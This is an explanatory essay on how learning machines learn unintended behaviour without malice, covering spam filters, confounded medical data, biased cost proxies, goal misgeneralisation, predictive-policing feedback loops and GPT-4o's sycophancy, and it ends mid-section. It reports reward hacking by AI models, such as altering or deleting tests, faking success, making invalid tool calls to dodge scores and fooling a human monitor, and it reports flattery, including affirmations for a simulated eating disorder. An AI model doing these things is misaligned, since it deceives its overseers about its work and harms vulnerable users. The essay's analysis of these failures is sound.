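# Can a learning machine learn the wrong thing and cause harm without malice?

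## What is a learning machine, and what exactly is being claimed?

A learning machine is a computer system whose behaviour comes partly from data or experience, not just from rules its makers wrote. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, coined the term "machine learning" in 1959, and his draughts program was among the first to improve with practice. Spam filters, fraud detectors, recommendation feeds and the language models behind chatbots are all learning machines. Older expert systems are not, because specialists supply their facts and rules. A programmer who wants to know why an expert system did something can look up the rule, but a learning machine may have no such rule because nobody wrote one for that behaviour.

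A learning machine can pick up harmful behaviour from its inputs even though nobody wanted it to. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave a similar warning in 1960. *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) reports the view of Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, that computers asked to do dangerous jobs and to learn from experience may simply make mistakes. Dietterich thought machines bent on exterminating humanity were closer to science fiction, but he considered people who use AI to attack other computers a separate, real threat.

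Dietterich's "mistakes" also include ordinary breakdowns. Misdirected learning is a narrower category, in which the learning works as designed but produces behaviour its makers and users did not want. It excludes crashed disks and coding errors, because in both cases the machinery fails to do what its builders intended.

### A spam filter, worked by hand

A learning machine needs something to learn from and an objective, which is the measurable quantity that learning improves, such as a loss (a measure of error), a reward or a rating. The learning procedure finds a small adjustment to the machine that would improve the objective, makes it, and repeats the process, often millions of times. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding commentary on the EU's AI Act, describe the main varieties of learning. In supervised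 learning, people label the examples with the right answers. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data, as when a language model trains by predicting the next word of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the machine tries actions, and a reward function scores the results.

*Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training* (Goodman and Yih, 2006) describes a supervised filter simple enough to run with a pocket calculator. Each word has a weight that starts at zero. When a message arrives, the filter adds up the weights of its words to get a sum s, and converts the sum into a probability of spam, p = eˢ / (1 + eˢ). If p is above a threshold (0.5 in the paper's algorithm), the filter predicts spam. If the user then labels the message spam, the weight of every word in it rises by (1 − p) × rate, where the rate is a fixed step size. If the user labels it good, each weight falls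 by p × rate. The training objective is the logarithm of the probability that the filter assigned to the correct labels, where "correct" can only mean the labels somebody chose.

Suppose a patient signed up for her clinic's newsletter, has grown tired of it, and clicks "spam" because that is quicker than unsubscribing. Goodman and Yih typically used a rate of 0.02, but a rate of 1 makes the movement easier to see.

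| Words in the message | Sum of weights | Probability of spam | Where it goes | Her click | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clinic, monthly, newsletter | 0 | 0.50 | inbox | spam | 0.50 for each word |
| clinic, appointment, Thursday | 0.50 | 0.62 | junk | good, if she finds it | clinic −0.12; appointment and Thursday −0.62 |
| clinic, monthly, newsletter | 0.88 | 0.71 | junk | none | unchanged |
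| clinic, appointment, Friday | −0.74 | 0.32 | inbox | none | unchanged |

The filter did well by its own measure from the start. Her first click raised the probability it gave her label for the newsletter from 0.50 to 0.82, but the same click also sent a message about a medical appointment to the junk folder. She had meant "no more newsletters", but the filter could link her click to only three words, one of which the clinic also uses in its letters to patients.

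If she finds the letter and marks it as not spam, the second click teaches the filter the distinction she wanted, as the last two rows show. If she never opens the junk folder, she never corrects the filter. Its output has then shaped the data it learns from, which is the simplest kind of feedback loop. Engineers can make such errors rarer. At a learning rate of 0.02, the first click would have moved each weight only to 0.01, which matters little in a filter with a long history. Goodman and Yih also mention a threshold of 0.9, which would have let the appointment through, along with more spam.

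Large mail services train their spam filters on labels pooled from many users. Microsoft trained its SmartScreen filter on millions of messages that hundreds of thousands of Hotmail subscribers had volunteered to classify. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) describes services such as Yahoo! Mail and Gmail as training on users' labels too. If one person marks a newsletter as spam because they are tired of it, that label slightly affects how a pooled filter sorts other people's mail.

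### What changes, and when

The patient's filter changed while she was using it, but many learning machines don't change during use. The European Commission separates a system's building phase from its use phase, and a system can count as AI even if it doesn't adapt during use. This legal category is wider than "learning machine" because it also includes expert systems. A filter that its makers train on a fixed set of labelled mail and then install unchanged has learned only before release. It will keep making the same mistakes until somebody retrains it. Learning after release means any change in behaviour from experience once the system is in use.

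Another distinction is what changes when a machine learns. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Word weights are one example, and a large language model has billions of parameters. Fine-tuning changes parameters by training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, and engineers can do it before or after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a commercial case. Their company, Cursor, sells a code editor with a model called Composer. Cursor turns users' responses into reward signals, recalculates the model's parameters, and can ship a new version as often as every five hours.

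Stored memory can change a machine's behaviour by changing the text it reads, while its parameters stay the same. Many agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions rather than only answer questions, keep notes on past tasks and read them before the next one. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives several examples, including Voyager, which builds up a library of executable skills, and adds the sensible condition that a stored record must affect later behaviour. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is stricter and excludes agents that merely append every interaction to a store. The looser test seems better for the question of harm. If an old record alters what the machine does next, the machine has learned from it, whether or not anyone chose what went into the store.

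One formula covers all of these cases. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write it for agents, building on earlier work that includes *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025):

θ(i+1) = f(θ(i), τ(i), r(i))

Here i numbers the tasks in order. θ(i) is everything in the system that learning can change, as it stands at task i. For Shao and colleagues, that means the model's parameters, memory, tools and workflow; for the spam filter, it is the list of weights. τ(i) is the experience, a record of the situations the machine encountered and the actions it took. r(i) is the feedback on that experience, which may come from outside (a click, a test result) or from the system's own assessment of its work. f is the update rule, which turns the old state, the experience and the feedback into a new state. In the filter, f adds (1 − p) × rate or subtracts p × rate.

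Designers choose f so that the machine scores well over many tasks, and in Shao and colleagues' formulation the score is a function of τ and r. No symbol represents what the people involved wanted, so their wishes can affect the machine only through the feedback or the designers' choice of f.

### The argument

1. A learning machine's behaviour comes partly from its inputs: examples, experience and feedback.
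2. Inputs and objectives are imperfect carriers of what people want.
3. Learning improves the objective, not the wish behind it.
4. The machine can act on the world, either directly or through people who rely on its outputs.
5. So harm can follow with no ill will in the machine, its makers, its users or those who supply its inputs.

Strictly, the conclusion also requires that the gap between the machine's objective and what people wanted sometimes hurts somebody. It would be odd if it never did, and the missed appointment is one example. But the premises are different kinds of factual claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

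To show that a machine's behaviour comes partly from its inputs, an experimenter has to hold the machine fixed and vary its experience. Shao and colleagues did this with a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large language model. The agent went through three rounds of software-repair tasks and drew strategies from its attempts. In a separate safety test, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this experience and 54.4% with its own strategies in the prompt. Its parameters had not changed, and no adversary had altered the strategies. This result from one model on one test shows that experience can change behaviour a great deal, but not how often it does.

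Testing the claim about imperfect carriers means comparing the labels a machine learns from with what people want, measured separately if possible. A click on "spam" is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, just as medical cost can be used in place of medical need. Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, used data from Hotmail, which polled over 200,000 volunteers daily about messages from their own mail. Of 2.67 million messages from April and May 2007, at least 8.1% belonged to mailings that between 20% and 80% of recipients called spam. Counting every mailing with any disagreement raised the share to 21.2%, though some of that disagreement would be mistakes. Even an ideal filter that gave each mailing the label most recipients chose would have been wrong for about 1.5% of messages. Chang, Yih and McCann also note that users commonly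 report newsletters they had signed up for as spam, as the patient did. Learning each user's habits caught up to 40% more of the spam among disputed mail. The figures are old and come from one service, but there is no reason to think that people have since come to agree about newsletters.

Given the formula, learning improves the objective rather than what people wanted, almost by definition. Evidence is needed to show that the two diverge in practice, with a score that holds up or rises while the result people wanted does not. Jackson and colleagues describe an example. Cursor at first threw away training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the bad score. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the objective in a way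 that defeats its purpose. The engineers fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

A more public case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, using a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model began flattering users. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. It later added that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Both companies were diagnosing their own products, but Cursor's diagnosis is easier to believe because Cursor identified one mechanism and one repair, whereas OpenAI had changed several things at once and could say only that each may have contributed.

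Even simple software can act on the world, and we can check this by tracing cause and effect in incident records. In *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017), a Florida appeals court considered a law firm that had missed the deadline to appeal an order to pay attorneys' fees. The court clerk's system had emailed the order and the firm's server had accepted it, but nobody at the firm saw it. The firm had set its filter to delete suspected spam permanently and without notice, and a technical consultant testified that the filter might have deleted the order. *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure*, in the ABA Journal, cited a local newspaper's report that up to $1 million in fees was at stake. The case supports the premise that machines can act on the world, but the opinion does not establish whether this filter had learned from data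 or followed fixed rules. The case also shows that the harm a machine can do depends on what people allow it to do, since the firm could have recovered wrongly flagged mail if it had set the filter to move suspected spam to a junk folder.

### Where malice could lie

Danger is the capacity to cause harm, whatever anyone intends. Intent is choosing an act to bring about a result, as an end or as a means. Malice is narrower than intent, because it requires wanting the harm for its own sake or acting out of ill will. Anyone who claims that a harm came about without malice has to check for malice in the machine, its makers, its users and the suppliers of its inputs.

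In the clinic example, the letter ended up in the junk folder without malice from the filter, its makers, its user or the supplier of its inputs. The filter is a list of word weights and has no intentions, though intention comes in degrees and the matter is less simple for more capable systems. Its makers wanted less spam. The patient, who was both the user and the supplier of inputs, wanted fewer newsletters.

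Misuse, the use of a system in a way that causes harm, may come from ill will, carelessness or misunderstanding. People can therefore be at fault without malice. The Florida firm wished its client no harm, but it had rejected its consultant's advice, partly to save money, and the court refused to excuse it. Inputs can also be wrong through either error or malice. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, described real users' labels as "often mistaken, inconsistent, or even maliciously inaccurate", and found that such feedback could harm or even break the best filters of the day. Their fixes worked against random errors but much less well against the errors people actually make. Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of bad inputs so that a machine learns something harmful. It exploits the same dependence on inputs that allows an honest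 click to lead a machine to learn the wrong thing.

### How little the conclusion commits anyone to

The conclusion is that harm *can* follow, and one well-documented case is enough to establish it. Estimating how likely harm is would require more than additional cases; one would need to know how often machines learn the wrong thing, how often somebody notices in time, and how many systems are running. Nor does the argument establish how large the harm would be, which depends on what the machine controls and whether anyone can reverse what it does. The same misplaced weight can make a reader miss one newsletter or a patient miss her treatment.

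The argument doesn't imply that malice is harmless, or rule it out in any of the four places. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks and sorts them by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The project's website, MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which is broader than malice. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, gives figures from an earlier edition for risks arising after deployment. Intentional human acts made up 18% of all entries, and unintentional results of AI systems made up 15%. These are shares of the risks experts have described as possible, so they don't measure how often either kind of harm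 occurs.

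## How can a machine learn the wrong thing from accurate data?

The patient's click on "spam" was a poor label because it did not express what she meant. Machines can also learn the wrong thing from records that are entirely correct. The records may reflect a decision that the machine's users are about to change, measure something that only resembles what people care about, or fit several different rules equally well. A machine that searches for high scores can also find ways of scoring that its makers never considered.

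### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the most accurate models were never used in patient care. These were neural networks, whose many parameters are hard for people to interpret. Another program learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

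The researchers asked doctors about the rule at their next project meeting, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

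An invented example shows how dangerous such a rule could be. Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 pneumonia patients and recorded every case correctly.

| Patients | Number | Care they received | Deaths | Death rate in the records | Death rate if sent home (not in the records) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 100 | intensive care | 5 | 5% | 30% |
| Without asthma | 900 | ordinary ward | 99 | 11% | 14% |

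A model trained on these records learns that patients with asthma have a 5% risk of dying and the others 11%. Both figures are right for patients who get the usual care. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it sends home the patients with asthma, and 30 of the next 100 such patients die instead of 5.

The reason is visible in the sum that produces the recorded rate:

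P(death | asthma) = P(death | asthma, intensive care) × P(intensive care | asthma) + P(death | asthma, home) × P(home | asthma)

With the invented numbers, this is 0.05 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.05. The 30% is multiplied by zero because the hospital never sent anyone with asthma home. The record is confounded, meaning it mixes the effect of asthma with the effect of the treatment asthma patients received.

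The usual check on a model would not catch this. Engineers hold back some of the records, then test the model's predictions on them. But the patients in those records received the same care as the others, so a model that treats asthma as protective does better on the test.

No patient came to harm, because the researchers considered the neural networks too risky for a clinical trial. They chose logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the spam filter, although it was clearly less accurate on one dataset. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but anyone could see the weight and change it. The researchers could have repaired the neural networks for asthma too, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues found some support for that worry. They trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from the project, and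 in it chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected that early and aggressive treatment was again the reason, but they had not confirmed it.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, which is what the records show. A doctor deciding whether to withhold that care needs to know what would happen without it. So nobody could tell from the data alone whether this model had learned the wrong thing, because that depends on how the model is used.

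### Predicting cost instead of need

The pneumonia project was right to predict death, but in other cases the machine predicts a proxy. Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, such tools were used to score about 200 million Americans a year.

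The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They had each patient's score, the insurance claims it was based on and separate health records, including laboratory results. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

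The algorithm did not use race as an input. The problem came from its label, the patient's total medical cost in the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other obstacles to care, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate the needs of people who got less care.

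To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients near the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

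| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubled when the algorithm predicted illness instead of cost. The patients and the training method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the label caused much of the disparity. The share still fell well short of the simulation's 46.5%, but the simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which an algorithm has to predict.

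The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. It measured 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

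It is hard to find malice in this case. The programme was partly meant to save money, and predicting cost was standard practice in companies, non-profit hospitals and government agencies.

### The coin at the end of the level

Even a perfectly accurate training signal may not determine how a machine will behave in new situations. In the simple video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of each level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, exactly as the researchers intended. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the hazards skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of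 the level.

On every training level, a reward for reaching the end of the level would have equalled the actual reward for reaching the coin. Any adjustment that increased one would have increased the other equally, so the score did not favour finding the coin over reaching the end. The outcome therefore depended on which behaviour was easier for this kind of model to learn, and "move right" seems to have been easier than "find the coin".

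Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as though it were pursuing a different goal. Under their formal definition, an agent has misgeneralised if its actions are more probable if something is optimising a reward than if nothing is, yet it earns little of the reward it was supposed to earn. The definition concerns only what the agent does, so it doesn't require the agent to want anything. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than a program that could not see coins would have.

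The same researchers found the pattern in other games. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys, and keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned it nothing.

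A better-known story of this kind may never have happened. The US Army supposedly trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but all the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Commenters on *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, an online discussion of the story, traced it back to a 1992 paper but found no original experiment. CoinRun is much better evidence because other researchers have repeated it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same failure when the coin was fixed at the end of the level during training, and reports that the failure disappeared when training placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of the level.

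More recent work looks for training methods that give more weight to the rare cases where two goals require different actions. Suppose one level in 1,000 has its coin in an unusual place. An agent that always runs to the end loses only 0.1% of the available reward on average, so training that stops within 1% of the best possible average may never correct it. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible result on a particular level, and on the unusual level the agent misses all of the reward. Training that minimises the worst regret therefore gives weight to that level even though it is rare.

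*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows in theory that goal misgeneralisation can result from approximately maximising average reward, but not from minimising the worst expected regret. In small grid-based games, existing regret-based training methods were less prone to the problem than the standard method, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires. The result is promising, but these games are far simpler than a task like writing software.

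### Why training finds loopholes

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but in reward hacking the machine can earn the reward without doing the job, as Composer did with its invalid tool calls. Researchers had seen this many times in laboratories before 2025. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) mentions a boat in a video game that learned to set itself on fire to earn points, and a robot that learned to fool its human monitor into thinking it had succeeded.

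Many examples now come from coding agents. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a common way of training them. The builders find a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public software project, restore a copy of the project to its state before the fix, and ask the agent to repair the bug. They base the reward on hidden tests that fail before the repair and should pass afterwards. But an agent can also pass by altering or deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, or making the program exit early and report success. It may even find the original fix in its copy of the project.

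An invented example shows why training tends to find such gaps. Suppose an agent honestly attempts 99% of its tasks and succeeds in 30% of those attempts. In the other 1%, it tries a trick that always passes the tests but repairs nothing. After each round, training multiplies each behaviour's share by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Rounds of training | Share of attempts using the trick | Tests passed | Bugs really fixed |
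|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 27% |
| 4 | 55% | 69% | 13% |
| 6 | 93% | 95% | 2% |

The score triples while the useful work almost disappears. Nobody told the agent to cheat. The update rule increases whatever passes more often, whether or not it is cheating, and the trick passes more often than honest work. If honest work passed 95% of the time, the trick would still make up only about 1.4% of attempts after six rounds. Training also can't reinforce a trick the agent never tries. This suggests that the danger is greatest when a task is hard, the loophole is easy, and the agent is capable enough to stumble on it.

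Real training is more complicated, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports something similar. It tracks cheating in several language models alongside a true reward that training doesn't use. Cheating began as the true reward levelled off in two models and as it fell in two others. Some models did not take up cheating. The timing fits the idea that models start to cheat when they can no longer improve honestly, although the cheating may itself have caused the fall. The cheating also carried over to harder programming problems, at lower rates than on easier ones.

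Reward hacking also occurs in finished products. The *EvilGenie* benchmark (2025) found it in all three commercial coding agents it tested, even on clearly stated problems. It was far more common on ambiguous problems, but the benchmark had only nine of those, compared with 145 clear ones. Reward hacking declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, so more capable models don't necessarily do it more.

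*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that "character training" based on rules or values did not prevent reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to earn reward. The study took gpt-oss-20b, an openly available language model, and versions of it that had first gone through character training, then trained them all on coding tasks with exploitable rewards. The main evaluation used problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Because the experiment deliberately rewarded cheating, it shows what the models could learn under pressure but not how often they would cheat in ordinary use.

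Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking learned in realistic training had spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. This effect is broader than the one in *Countdown-Code*, where models that cheated on one set of programming tests also cheated on another. Anthropic's finding resembles emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behaviour much more widely. If the effect is common, engineers can't assume that a loophole in one test will affect only that test.

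### Would better data remove the problem?

Engineers found at least a partial remedy in each of the main cases, and Obermeyer and colleagues say that biases from labels are fixable. So it is partly right to call these errors ordinary bugs that better data would remove. But "better data" can mean more records of the same kind, more facts about each case, or records of a different kind, and these have different effects.

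More records of the same kind would not help the invented hospital. With a million patients instead of 1,000, its model would estimate the 5% more precisely, but the records would still contain nothing about patients with asthma who went home. Recording each patient's treatment would help only if some patients with asthma had gone home and were otherwise similar to those who stayed. A trial that sent patients home at random would provide the missing data, but Caruana and colleagues note that changing people's care to collect cleaner data is usually unethical. In practice, doctors who knew why the pattern existed provided the fix, which required a model that somebody could read and edit.

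When a model is trained to predict a proxy, extra information can make it worse at predicting the real target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give an example about arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed area than the other. If crime is about equally common in both areas, the person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model will therefore improve its predictions of arrests while making its predictions of crime less accurate.

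Their general result concerns a true outcome Y, a proxy Y′, the facts X already in the model and one additional fact Z. If the model's prediction depends on Z in a linear way, leaving Z out improves its predictions of Y whenever

sign(E[Cov(Y, Z | X)]) = −sign(E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)])

In words, among people with the same X, the additional fact rises with the proxy but falls as the truth rises, or the reverse. The usual advice to include everything holds if the proxy differs from the truth only by random, independent error. But people use proxies when they can't observe the truth, so they often have to guess whether the error is of this kind.

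Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on the health-cost case, using a synthetic version of the patient data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one using 150 facts about each patient and the other using only the 128 about current health, which left out past costs and demographics. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the programme, and it enrolled more Black patients. It still predicted cost instead of health need, but it had less information about how the two differed.

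The sceptic's case is strongest for goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. New data may help even without labels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin after further training in levels where the coin had been moved, even though it received no information about rewards there. But the data has to vary in the right way. The original agent's training levels differed in almost everything except the coin's position. In a maze game, agents kept using location as a guide until the researchers had spread the target over quite a large area. Somebody has to suspect that the coin's position matters before they will vary it, which is easy in a game with one coin and much harder for an agent that handles office work.

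More data does little to stop reward hacking while the loophole stays open. In the invented coding example, extra tasks with the same weak tests would give the agent more practice at exploiting them. The fix is to change what earns the reward, as Cursor did when it counted invalid tool calls as failures. Engineers can also reward correct intermediate steps along with final results. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can verify each step. It finds no demonstration that the method catches an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long series of actions.

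"Bug" is also a slightly misleading word here. A programmer normally finds a bug by comparing what the software does with what it is supposed to do, but in all four mechanisms, checking against the training objective would reveal no error. The asthma rule improved the model's test results, the health algorithm predicted costs accurately, the CoinRun agent collected its coins in training, and a coding agent that cheats passes its tests. People found these errors by using something the objective left out, such as a doctor's knowledge, separate health records, or a level with the coin in a different place.

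## How can a machine's own actions mislead its later learning?

Once a model is in use, its decisions affect which new records are created. A bank that uses a model to choose borrowers finds out only whether the people it lent to repay, and the patient's spam filter gets no correction for a letter she never sees. If engineers train the next version on such data, an early error can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Such feedback loops are common enough that the EU's AI Act will require makers to guard against them in high-risk systems that keep learning.

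### Patrols and recorded crime

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. They distinguish discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol, from reported incidents, such as emergency calls from residents. Officers discover incidents only where they go, so the software influences which discovered incidents enter its own data.

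Their model is an urn, a standard device in probability theory. Imagine a city with one patrol and two districts, A and B. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, marked with its district. Each morning someone draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the district marked on it, and puts the ball back. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in district A and λ_B in district B. If the officer finds one, another ball for that district goes into the urn. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn, the chance of adding an A ball on any day is

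n_A / (n_A + n_B) × λ_A

The first factor is the chance of looking in A, and the second is the chance of finding something there. The record shows only their product.

The table follows an invented city where the true crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. The city sends out 1,000 patrols a month, split evenly at first and then in proportion to the crimes its officers recorded the month before. If patrols matched crime, B would get 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. The table's figures are averages, so they leave out random variation.

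| Month | Patrols to A | Patrols to B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 49 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 109 |

Patrols are evenly split in the first month, so the records are in the right proportion, and the city divides its patrols correctly in month 2. B's records then exceed A's both because B has slightly more crime and because it had more patrols, but the city treats the whole difference as crime. The ratio of B's patrols to A's therefore grows by 10% every month, and after four years A has almost no recorded crime, although its true rate is still 10%.

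The city in the table forgets everything older than a month, whereas Ensign and colleagues' basic urn keeps every ball. They prove that it eventually sends all patrols to the district with more crime, however small the difference. If x is A's share of the balls, its average drift has the same sign as

(λ_A − λ_B) × x × (1 − x)

When B has more crime, this is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so A's share keeps falling towards zero.

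This can take a very long time, though. If the urn starts with ten balls for each district and grows by the average amount each day, B gets about 54% of patrols after 1,000 days and 59% after 10,000. Reaching 90% takes billions of years because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck matter more than the small difference in crime. If the districts have identical crime rates, luck alone determines the split, and an urn that starts with one ball for each district is equally likely to settle on any split.

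Forgetting old records speeds up the runaway. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial program, it trained on only the latest 180 days of data. They also added gradual forgetting to the urn and ran it on drug crime figures for Oakland, California, compiled by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The two districts with the most police records had 609 and 379 incidents. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of the patrols split between them, but the urn eventually sent it all of them. Another district, chosen at random, had only 7 recorded incidents. The first district had 87 times as many, although its estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high.

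The correction relies on the city knowing where it sent its patrols. If A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%, equal crime rates will produce nine times as many records from A. Ensign and colleagues therefore discard 90% of the discovered incidents from A and 10% of those from B. If p_A and p_B are the two shares of patrols, the chance of adding a ball becomes p_A × λ_A × p_B for A and p_B × λ_B × p_A for B. Both contain the factor p_A × p_B, which cancels, so balls are added to the urn in the ratio λ_A to λ_B.

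Survey statisticians get the same result without discarding data, by dividing each record by the chance of observing it. In month 3 of the table, A's 45 crimes divided by 0.452 come to about 100, and B's 60 divided by 0.548 come to about 110, which is the true ratio. The method works only if every district has some chance of a patrol. It could not have helped the hospital that never sent a patient with asthma home, because there would have been no records of such patients being sent home to weight.

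In the simulations, the corrected urns settled near the right split. PredPol's predictions still fluctuated after the researchers filtered its inputs, but they did so around the right values.

In a real city, police also receive reports from residents, which don't depend on where the patrol went. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6% in the example above, slightly more than the correct 52.4%. For Oakland's busiest district compared with the randomly chosen one, it gives 65.9% instead of the correct 61.0%, so the runaway becomes a moderate bias. But these figures assume that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't. Without that assumption, their correction might not work either. Their results come from mathematics and simulation, so they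 show how such a loop can arise but not how much it has distorted any police force's patrols.

### The GPT-4o update

When a machine learns from people's approval, its actions can change the people judging it as well as what they see. A chatbot's answer can change how its user feels about that answer, whereas a patrol does not change what counts as a crime.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong when the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to GPT-4o's training in April 2025. Other reward signals cover qualities such as correctness and safety, and the weight given to each signal affects the result. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

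The new version was sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that win approval with flattering or agreeable answers instead of better ones. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

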